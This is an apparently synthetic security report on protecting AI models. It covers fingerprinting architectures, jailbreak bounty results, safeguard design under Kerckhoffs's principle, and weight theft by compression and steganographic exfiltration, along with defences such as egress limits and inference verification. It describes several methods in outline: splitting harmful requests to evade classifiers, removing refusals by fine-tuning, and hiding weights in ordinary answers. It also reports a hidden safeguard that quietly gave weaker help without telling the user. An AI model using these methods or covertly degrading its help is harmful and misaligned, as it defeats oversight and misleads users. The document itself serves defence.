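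Someone who can watch a customer's network traffic may be able to identify the model behind it without an account. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that the timing and size of bursts in encrypted traffic differ enough between models to tell them apart. This identifies which known model is answering, but it does not measure an unknown model's layers. The patterns also come partly from the serving system.

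### Building a closer stand-in

Attackers can use what they learn about a model's architecture to choose a stand-in, a model they run privately to test attacks before trying them on the real service. This testing is useful only if an attack that works on the stand-in also works on the real service.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested open models and versions of them that had received further training. Prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards worked better against a further-trained version when the researchers had developed them on the model it was trained from than on an unrelated model.

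The attackers in this study had the parent's weights, not just a description of its architecture. Someone who knows only the number of layers and the hidden size can train a model of the same shape, but it will learn different weights and may have different weaknesses. Tan and colleagues' result therefore shows that a company building its product on a downloadable model should worry more about outsiders learning the model's name than its dimensions. It does not show that architecture alone makes a good stand-in.

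The name of a product's parent model is hard to hide. Li found that two models that give the same wrong answers to obscure questions are likely to share weights or ancestry. Li also cites LLMmap, a tool that identified the model behind an API more than 95% of the time across 42 model versions. A company that builds on a parent model should assume that attackers can rehearse their attacks on that parent, and it should test its own product the same way.

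### Flaws that exist in only one design

An attacker who knows the architecture can also work out which published weaknesses might apply, such as those of mixture-of-experts models. These models divide the work of a layer among several smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects which experts process each token. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large model, because most of its weights are not used for any one token.

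*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) reports a flaw in one version of this design, expert-choice routing. Each expert has a fixed number of places and fills them from a whole batch of text, which may include requests from several customers. One customer's text can take a place that another's would have had, which slightly changes the other customer's output. Yona and colleagues showed that an attacker could use these changes to check guesses about someone else's prompt. In an ordinary dense model, which has no experts, requests in the same batch cannot affect each other in this way.

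Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full, but under conditions that heavily favoured the attacker. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model, and replaced its usual router with an expert-choice one. The attacker had a complete copy of the model and controlled which requests shared a batch. They called the attack infeasible against real systems, partly because their method has to consider every combination of experts that might process a token. With eight experts in each of two layers, there are 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations. With 32 such layers, there would be 2²⁵⁶.

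An outsider who knows that a service uses expert-choice routing knows to look for this type of flaw, but still lacks the copy of the model needed to exploit it. The provider can remove the flaw without hiding the design by keeping one customer's text from affecting how the model handles another's. Yona and colleagues also suggest adding randomness to the routing, which would disrupt the precise arrangement the attack depends on.

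Mixture-of-experts models can also have weaknesses in their safeguards. *SAFEx* (2025) warns that a model's safety can depend on a few experts. *SEAL* (2026) describes attacks that steer text away from the experts that matter for safety, and others that remove the safeguards by disabling 1% to 5% of the model's neurons. It proposes strengthening the safeguards in shared experts, which the router cannot skip because they process every token. An attacker cannot disable neurons without the weights, and knowing that a model has experts does not reveal which ones its safeguards depend on.

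### Estimating the cost of a copy

A rival can use the basic dimensions to estimate what a similar model would cost to run. For a common design based on Meta's Llama models, Ellis and colleagues' formula for the parameter count *P* comes to roughly:

*P* ≈ 13*Ld*² + 2*Vd*

*V* is the size of the vocabulary. A model with 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 7.8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up a 15.6-gigabyte file. A rival could work out which chips it needs to hold the model, and a thief would know how large a file to look for.

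Errors in the hidden size matter more than errors in depth, because the formula squares *d*. If an outsider overestimates the hidden size by 40%, the estimated parameter count nearly doubles. A leaked configuration file would give an outsider the exact numbers for free, so it would be more useful for this purpose than any of the API methods.

But Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that a competitor could not improve its own model just by knowing another's hidden size. This seems right for dimensions, which mostly reflect how much a company was willing to spend. It is less convincing for a new type of layer or a better way to route tokens, which RAND would class as an algorithmic insight. None of the API methods described here recovers such a design idea, but leaked code could reveal one.

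An attacker who knows the architecture still needs the weights to run the model, train away its refusals or calculate its exact response to a prompt. Distillation requires neither the weights nor knowledge of the architecture.

### Which API restrictions are worth their cost

Each restriction blocks only some of these methods, and most take something away from ordinary customers.

| Restriction | Effect on attackers | Cost to honest users |
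|---|---|---|
| Remove the logit bias | Blocks the cheap 2024 method | They cannot steer the model towards or away from particular tokens |
| Replace the bias with a list of banned tokens | Also blocks the 2024 method | They can still ban words, but lose finer control |
| Forbid bias and logprobs in the same request | Makes the 2024 method about ten times as expensive | Small, unless they need both at once |
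| Remove logprobs | Also blocks NightVision's estimate of hidden size | They lose a way to check which model is answering |
| Add noise to the logits | Blocks the 2024 method if there is enough noise | The scores become less useful |
| Delay cached replies to match new ones | Hides the evidence that Gu and colleagues used | They lose the extra speed, though the provider still saves computing power |

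Carlini and colleagues also suggest that providers mislead attackers by adding dimensions to the last layer and filling them with weak random noise, which makes the model appear wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, appear to have one of 1,024. Customers would hardly notice the difference. Limiting how many biased requests each customer can make is less practical, because attackers can open several accounts and the provider would have to track everyone's queries together.

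Whether to offer logprobs is the hardest choice, because they also help customers hold a provider to account. Finlayson and colleagues showed that an outsider can use them to detect unannounced changes. If the logits change but the flat space they occupy does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the last layer has changed. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues thought this benefit outweighed the harm and that providers did not need to change their APIs.

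Replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens is a good compromise. It blocks the only method that found exact sizes for a few dollars, but still lets customers block tokens, one of the bias's most common uses. Without the bias, returning a single logprob per token adds little risk of exposing the architecture, because an attacker needs hundreds of billions of tokens to get a rough answer. Providers may still want to withhold logprobs because they also make a model easier to copy.

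No restriction on scores or timing will hide a model's approximate size, because Li's questions measure what the model knows, and a provider cannot withhold the knowledge its customers pay for. Providers should therefore plan their defences assuming that outsiders know roughly how large their models are.

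## Building safeguards that still work when their design is known

A company can build safeguards that work even when attackers know their design. This matters because it cannot make leaked source code secret again or stop outsiders from estimating the size of its model. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure when an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

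### What Kerckhoffs asked for

In January 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. It lists six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would share indefinitely. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

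Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks and machines that make a cipher work, not hiding the key. An army that gives codebooks to many officers risks losing a codebook in every battle, even if all the officers are loyal. He wanted French military schools to teach the method openly, and did not mind if neighbouring countries copied it.

Adversa AI cited Kerckhoffs's principle in criticizing Claude Code but left out its exception for the key. That exception matters because any system that lets some people in and keeps others out must keep something secret. Kerckhoffs wanted that secret to be small and easy to change.

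### Why a learned safeguard has no key

Encryption fits the principle exactly. Someone who knows every detail of an encryption method with a 128-bit key still faces 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a key leaks, its owner generates another and keeps the same method. Permissions fit almost as well. Attackers gain little from learning that only three engineers may open a repository, provided the server checks each person's credentials, which serve as the key.

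Learned safeguards, which get their behaviour from training, include classifiers and a model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers are usually smaller models that inspect requests and answers and block those that look harmful. The boundary between what a classifier allows and what it blocks depends on all its weights together, and nobody has a complete list of its mistakes. An attacker needs only one input that it misjudges, and can find one by trial and error without stealing anything. The company can retrain the classifier, but a new version trained on similar data may repeat many of the old mistakes.

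Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test with 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Against Claude alone, 86% succeeded. When classifiers protected it, 4.4% did, or about 440 prompts. That is a large improvement, but 10,000 guesses at a 128-bit key would have practically no chance of finding it.

Kerckhoffs asked for a cipher that was unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. A learned safeguard can aim for a weaker version of this standard, in which an attack takes more effort than the result is worth, even for an attacker who knows the design.

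### The case for keeping details secret

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden safeguard. When a classifier detected that someone was using the model to develop frontier language models, Fable 5 gave less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic explained that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It said a hidden safeguard could target fewer requests, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

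Secrecy also makes attacks take more effort. An attacker can use each visible refusal to plan the next attempt, but finding a classifier's blocking threshold this way takes repeated failures. An attacker who already knows the exact score at which the classifier blocks a request can aim just below it.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries similarly argued that military orders mattered for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read every other message encrypted with the same key. Jailbreaks pose the same problem, because finding one may take great skill but anyone can copy it. A company that relies on secrecy therefore has to use the time it gains to build a stronger safeguard.

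### The case for disclosure

Anthropic reversed its decision the day after the release and apologised. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which some AI researchers had also criticised.

Hidden safeguards make a product harder to trust, because a researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard interfered. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should take guarantees about how a model behaves in use as seriously as their published descriptions of how it should behave.

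Disclosure also exposes assumptions that a company's staff have stopped questioning, such as the belief that nobody would put more than 50 commands on one line. Outside tests can reveal large differences between products. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model.

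Developers already publish a good deal about their models and safeguards. Anthropic lists the kinds of cybersecurity work that Fable 5's classifiers should block, such as writing ransomware, and those they should allow, such as fixing known flaws. It also publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop users from extracting them from Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the design of another Anthropic safeguard in detail, including the formula that combines its two scores.

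OpenAI discloses less about its tests for biological risks. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announces an ongoing private programme whose participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement gives no results.

The best compromise is to publish what a safeguard covers, how it works and when it has acted, but keep its trained weights, exact thresholds and unfixed weaknesses private. Those details would help attackers most, and honest customers rarely need them. A company can still show these details to outside testers it trusts. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it builds safeguards after significant jailbreaks, it will share them with the US government for independent testing.

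### Design choices

**Rules meant to restrain customers belong on the company's server**, because customers can alter any program on their own computers. The company can also update the rules there for everyone at once. A server-side classifier has another advantage over refusals trained into the model, because a thief who has the weights can remove those refusals. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says its most important safeguards are separate from the model, so a user who gets past the model's refusals does not disable them.

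Some checks have to run locally. For example, a server may not know which file a symbolic link on a customer's laptop points to. These checks mostly protect customers from the model's mistakes or from malicious files, and the laptop's operating system can often enforce them more reliably than the agent harness.

A check that runs out of time, receives too much input or crashes should fail closed, blocking the action instead of asking the user. However, a faulty check can then stop legitimate work, and an attacker could cause such faults deliberately.

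A company can make blocked requests less disruptive by sending them to a less capable model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the customer usually still gets an answer from an Opus model. A company could use the same fallback when the classifier fails to respond. The fallback does not work for commands run on a customer's computer, because a weaker model could delete a file just as easily.

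Anthropic builds a safety margin into its classifiers by setting them to block some requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who finds a small gap will then often reach only material that the company would not have minded releasing. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

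This margin makes the model less useful to honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was delaying its release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

**Layered safeguards work better when they fail in different ways.** If an attack has to pass two layers that each miss 5% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of attacks will pass both. If both layers always miss the same attacks, 5% will still pass.

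Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers. One is an external model that reads the conversation, and the other is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity while it writes. The mistakes of the probe and the external model overlapped less than those of two external models, and the combination stopped more attacks than either classifier alone.

An attacker who knows the probe's design also cannot run a private copy of it without the protected model's weights. The weights work somewhat like a secret key, although a company cannot replace them quickly.

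Thresholds, blocked terms and account limits should be settings that staff can change on the server without releasing new software. Staff can then tighten a limit within minutes of learning that attackers have worked it out. If the underlying check is weak, changing the limit only delays attackers.

**Testers should include people who have read the code.** One group should receive the source code, the classifier's rules and its thresholds, while another sees only the product. If the informed group is much better at getting past the safeguard, the safeguard depends heavily on secrecy. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security.

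### What bounty programmes have found

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from versions of Claude protected by classifiers. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions. The first test had ten questions and the others had eight. Cunningham and colleagues also counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

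| System | Effort | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Not reported | 0 |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Not reported | 1, plus a borderline case |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1 |
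| Two-stage classifier, with a cheap first check | 569,000 queries | 5 | 0 within the bounty |
| Production version, with a linear probe | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 | 0 |

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use. The public demo held for five days, but four participants answered all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

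The demo was easier to attack than a real service in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts. A real attacker, however, would not have a seven-day limit.

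Attackers got past the system that used separate classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by getting the model to disguise its answer. Two such attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Even a safeguard that attackers can get past may therefore leave them with a much less useful model, though the size of the loss varies and better attacks could reduce it.

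The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence because the rate is based on one discovery in 198,000 queries. At the rate found for the system with separate classifiers, testers would have expected about 3.7 discoveries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence on computing overhead is stronger, because the production version added only 3.5% as much as the system with separate classifiers. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial.

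The two-stage result shows that how strong a defence appears depends on who tests it. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Defences tested only against uninformed attackers tend to look stronger than they are.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a narrower challenge, offering $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward and extended the programme to GPT-5.6. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the higher reward reflects a stronger safeguard.

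Anthropic says its permanent bounty programme also tests whether its monitoring detects the attacks. A company that detects an attack early can close the account or update the classifier before many people learn the method.

### A disclosure test

A company can check how much each control depends on secrecy before anything leaks. Staff assume an attacker has the complete design, work out what would fail, and estimate how long it would take to replace whatever must stay secret. If an attacker could do serious damage in that time, the company needs another layer of protection or a temporary measure it can switch on immediately.

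The classifier times below come from Anthropic's experience. The others are rough estimates for a well-run service.

| Control | What fails if the design is public | What must stay secret | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rule on the customer's machine | Nothing if the check is sound; attackers can find and use any gap | Nothing | Days to write a fix, weeks or more to reach every customer |
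| System prompt | Any rule that works only while users don't know it | Nothing | Minutes on a server, plus time for testing |
| Input classifier | Little if only the general design is public; much more if the weights are | Weights, exact thresholds, unfixed weaknesses | Minutes for a threshold, about two weeks or more for retraining |
| Encrypted reasoning block | Nothing if the encryption and checks are sound | The encryption key | Minutes to hours for the key, longer for a design flaw |
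| Access key | Nothing | The key itself | Minutes to issue, possibly days to update every program that uses it |

The blocking rule still works against attackers who know its design only if the program applies it to every command, however long. Engineers may be able to write a fix in a day, but the company cannot force a computer it does not control to install it.

A system prompt should never contain a password or be the only thing preventing a harmful action. The company can rewrite it quickly, but users may extract the new version just as quickly. Instructing the model "do not issue refunds above $100" is useful, but the payment server has to enforce the limit.

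The **input classifier** is the hardest of the five to replace. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after learning of Amazon's findings. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The August update to the biology classifier took several weeks, during which staff rewrote its rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

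An attacker can send thousands of requests in that time, so a company needs a temporary response, such as tightening a threshold or suspending suspicious accounts. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to monitor reports around the clock.

An **encrypted reasoning block** is a record of a model's hidden reasoning that the provider sends to a customer's software in unreadable form. The software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The server should accept a block only from the account, model and conversation it came from. Xint found this kind of flaw at OpenAI, where a server accepts blocks it should reject, and changing the encryption key does not fix it. After a key change, the server also can't read old blocks with the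 new key, so the provider may have to accept both keys for a short time or let open conversations lose their stored reasoning.

The **access key** comes closest to what Kerckhoffs wanted, since its format can be public and the owner can cancel it at any time. But he also warned that an army should not count on being able to change keys during a long campaign. A company faces the same difficulty if staff have copied one key into forty programs and nobody has a list of them. It should give each program its own key and practise replacing them, so that staff know how long a real replacement will take.

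## Keeping weights inside the data centre

Weights are the most damaging asset to lose, because a company cannot revoke a stolen copy as it would an access key. They are also the easiest to contain. Employees don't need to read the individual numbers to do their jobs, so the file can stay on a limited set of guarded machines, and a file of a trillion numbers is slow to move.

### What happens to the safeguards

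A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards on the company's servers, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans. The stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on examples of it complying with requests it used to refuse.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections assumes "the likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning", though Anthropic did not measure how easy it would be. The report concludes that a model might be unable to pass the company's misuse tests if outsiders had its weights. Even without fine-tuning, a thief could question the model in long conversations that a monitored service might cut off.

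### How long the file takes to move

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary broadband speed, sending it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, so a thief could finish over a weekend. At 1 megabit a second it takes 185 days. Security staff would have that long to notice, and the model might be out of date by the time the transfer finished.

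A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file first. Developers already compress models by a factor of two to four to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work quickly and well. A thief can compress further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far this compression could go in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short shared list, then repaired the result by fine-tuning. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of what the model's developer had used to train it.

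The table applies their compression levels to a trillion-weight model. The scores come from their tests of two much smaller models on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25%.

| Bits per weight | File size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | Exam score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days | Unchanged |
| 3.01 | 376 GB | 8.4 hours | 35 days | 65.5%, down from 70.5% (7-billion model) |
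| 1.5 | 188 GB | 4.2 hours | 17 days | 48.5%, down from 70.5% (7-billion model) |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 13 days | 54.9%, down from 56.5% (1.5-billion model) |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 1.6 hours | 6.7 days | 48.4%, down from 56.5% (1.5-billion model) |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Not tested |

Brown and colleagues compressed the smaller model about 14-fold, and it lost only 1.6 points. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, possibly because they repaired it with only 50 million tokens.

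Brown and colleagues claim in their abstract to compress weights 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", a stronger claim than these scores support. The higher figure depends on Llama 3 70B, whose weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits each. They did not run full tests on that compressed model, and small errors in the weights do not guarantee good answers. A company should plan for roughly tenfold compression and treat a hundredfold as possible. Even a damaged copy of a frontier model might be worth stealing if it still outperformed anything the thief could download.

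### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

If a company blocks unusual connections, a thief who has broken into one of its servers can still use steganography, which means hiding data in the innocent-looking answers that server sends to customers. For example, a choice between "big" and "large" can carry one bit. The thief opens many customer accounts, collects the answers and reassembles the data.

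Brown and colleagues estimate how many days this takes:

days = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

*M* is the model's size in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company detects the thief with probability *p* on any given day, the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days the theft takes.

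For a GPT-4-sized model, they assume 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, 32-fold compression, up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to 10% and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the highest values, the formula gives:

| What each user receives per day | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, compressed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
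| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

Compression makes the text-only attack practical, but one image per user helps the thief more, because it increases outgoing data about 50-fold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound, so that only text would need to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights.

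The success rates depend heavily on the assumed chance of detection. If it were 1% a day instead of 0.1%, the compressed text-only attack would succeed about 15% of the time instead of 83%. The model also assumes that sending more data doesn't make detection more likely, and leaves out the risk that staff notice the thief compressing the file on the company's machines.

### Fewer copies

Every copy of the weights gives attackers another place to steal them from. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common.

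Other copies are easier to overlook. A fine-tuning job may save unfinished weights to a folder that everyone on a shared cluster can read. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a thief might copy an encrypted backup from a poorly watched storage system, then need only its key from the guarded servers. Limits on large transfers would not stop the thief from taking the key, which is usually only a few dozen bytes long. The company should keep backup keys in hardware that never releases them and log every attempt to restore a backup.

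Keeping fewer copies of the weights forces researchers to work on shared machines and leaves the company with fewer backups if a site goes down. The measure usually fails when someone makes a temporary copy for convenience and forgets to delete it.

A company can also put hidden markers, like those RAND recommends for sensitive files, in the copies it has to keep. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit marker in one layer of a model, long enough to record where and when the company made the copy. This took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the marker survived a short round of fine-tuning. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

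### Two-person approval

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, explain why they need it and get a second person's approval. Access expires automatically. An outsider who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot reach the weights with that account alone.

Requiring a colleague to approve access to the weights delays urgent work and takes up the colleague's time. It fails if approvers agree to requests without reading them, or if a single flaw gives an attacker control of both the requester's and the approver's accounts. It also doesn't restrict software that already has permission to read the weights, such as a server that has to load the model to answer customers and does so without anyone approving each answer.

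Requiring approval also offers only limited protection against the people best placed to abuse the process. The ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covers, and the 2025 report defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A dishonest engineer with a plausible reason might well get a colleague's approval.

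### Hardened access software

Staff need to load models onto servers, test them and train them further, but they rarely need the weights file itself, because software can do these tasks without giving them a copy. That software has to be simple and hard to alter, since an attacker who took it over would also control the weights.

Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Every change needs a cryptographic signature showing who made it, and named teams are responsible for the most important parts. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on employees' devices, which it says blocks "less sophisticated malware".

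These controls prevent engineers from freely installing tools or quickly changing sensitive code, although Anthropic says its review process has not significantly slowed development. Approved software can still contain flaws, and urgent work creates pressure for exceptions. The report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do, so the written rules were stricter than actual practice.

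These measures were among more than 100 new controls. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, just above the 5% minimum the company had expected to need.

### Egress limits

Egress limits restrict how much data can leave the protected network. Unlike most security measures, they still help after an intruder has got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network, whatever method they used.

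Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" egress limits. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that removing a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken through most other defences. The company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made it better at detecting intrusions.

A busy service sends out too much legitimate data for a simple cap on outgoing traffic to be enough. If each of the 100 million daily users that Brown and colleagues assume receives ten pages of text, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the trillion-weight model. If the company divided this traffic equally among 50 sites and limited each to 60 gigabytes a day, a thief using one site's entire allowance would need 33 days to send out the original file, but only about two and a half days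 to send out the 144-gigabyte version.

The company also has to count traffic across all its sites together, because a limit on each machine would not stop an attacker who controlled enough of them. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 2-terabyte model, each server would have to send only 200 megabytes, which takes 27 minutes at 1 megabit a second.

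Strict limits can interrupt service when demand rises suddenly, and the company needs a separate, closely supervised way to move new models between sites. Text generally compresses better than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing text before it leaves, which would let the same traffic fit under a lower limit. The paper also proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The strongest would only answer a weaker model's questions, in very few bits, and the weaker model would write the full reply to the customer. This would leave a thief with very little outgoing data to hide weights in, but customers might get worse answers than the stronger model would have written.

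### Running answers a second time

An egress limit alone cannot distinguish a normal answer from one that carries hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues address this with inference verification, which checks that an answer came from a particular model running normally. They assume the worst case, where an attacker completely controls the server producing the answers.

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Someone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get almost the same answer. Hiding data in an answer changes some of its tokens, and a second run can reveal those changes.

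The check has three steps:

1. The company's API server records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
3. The verification server estimates how likely an honest server was to have chosen each token, and reports the suspicious ones to security staff.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the complete answer and can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Rinberg and colleagues say that hardware typically handles three to ten times as many tokens this way. The company can also check only a sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

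The second run never matches perfectly, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order when they are busy. In the experiments, about 98% of tokens had only one plausible value once the seed was fixed. For the other 2%, rounding differences could change which token was chosen. If an attacker could choose freely between two tokens in those cases, they could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if they could send any token at all.

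Real checks have to allow more leeway than this. Rinberg and colleagues tested their check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, an attacker who avoided detection could send out data at less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum rate, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. That rate is the most the check would let through, and a real attacker would probably achieve less.

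But the 200-day estimate holds only if the weights cannot be compressed. At 1.15 bits per weight, the theft would take about two weeks. Both figures also depend on the attacker collecting every answer the service sends. If the attacker received only the answers sent to 0.2% of users, as Brown and colleagues assume, the theft would take about 20 years even with compression. Finding and closing fake accounts therefore adds a great deal to the protection from verification.

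The rate of false alarms is unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as 0.01, or 1%, in their abstract, but as 0.01% in the body of the paper. A service that checked 10 billion tokens a day would have 100 million false alarms at the first rate and one million at the second. Either is too many for staff to investigate individually, so they would have to look for accounts or machines that produce unusually many suspicious tokens. The paper leaves open how best to combine the scores.

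The results also depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker has not compromised the verification server, and cannot use it to remove the weights.
- The records include every message that leaves, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the seed. Otherwise, they could try seeds until an honest answer happened to carry the right data.
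- The attacker cannot send information in other ways, such as by varying the delay between tokens.

Commercial services may also be less predictable than the test systems, which would give an attacker more places to hide data. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in its answers had more than one continuation. The figure was 0.2% for a different model running on a machine they controlled.

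An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company has built a verification prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also signs all token traffic between its internal systems, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. The company has not said how much hidden data its prototype would let through, so the 200-fold figure applies only to the research version.

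### Encrypted memory and confidential computing

Encryption protects weights well in storage and while they travel between machines. It is harder to use while a model is running, because the chip calculates with the unencrypted weights. Confidential computing helps by running software in an enclave, a part of the hardware that other programs and the machine's owner cannot read. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's needs.

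On recent Nvidia systems, an enclave can cover both the main processor and the AI chips. It encrypts the data that passes between them and shuts out the cloud provider's control software. This would stop a dishonest cloud administrator from reading the weights through that software, and an intruder from copying them as they move between the chips.

*CloakLM* says confidential computing adds roughly 10% to 20% to response time, and that most services run without it. The protection also has gaps. The enclave controls who can read an AI chip's memory but does not encrypt what is in it, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Someone with physical access to the chip might still recover the weights. If a model runs across several machines, one machine without an enclave can expose its share of the weights, and the protection does not cover ordinary network links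 between racks. An enclave also cannot stop software inside it from hiding weights in its answers.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM is a software system for companies that run models on rented chips. It assumes the company can trust its own server and software but not the hardware around them. An attacker might control a neighbouring computer, use another customer's chip on the same high-speed network, or attach a device to the connection between the processor and the AI chip.

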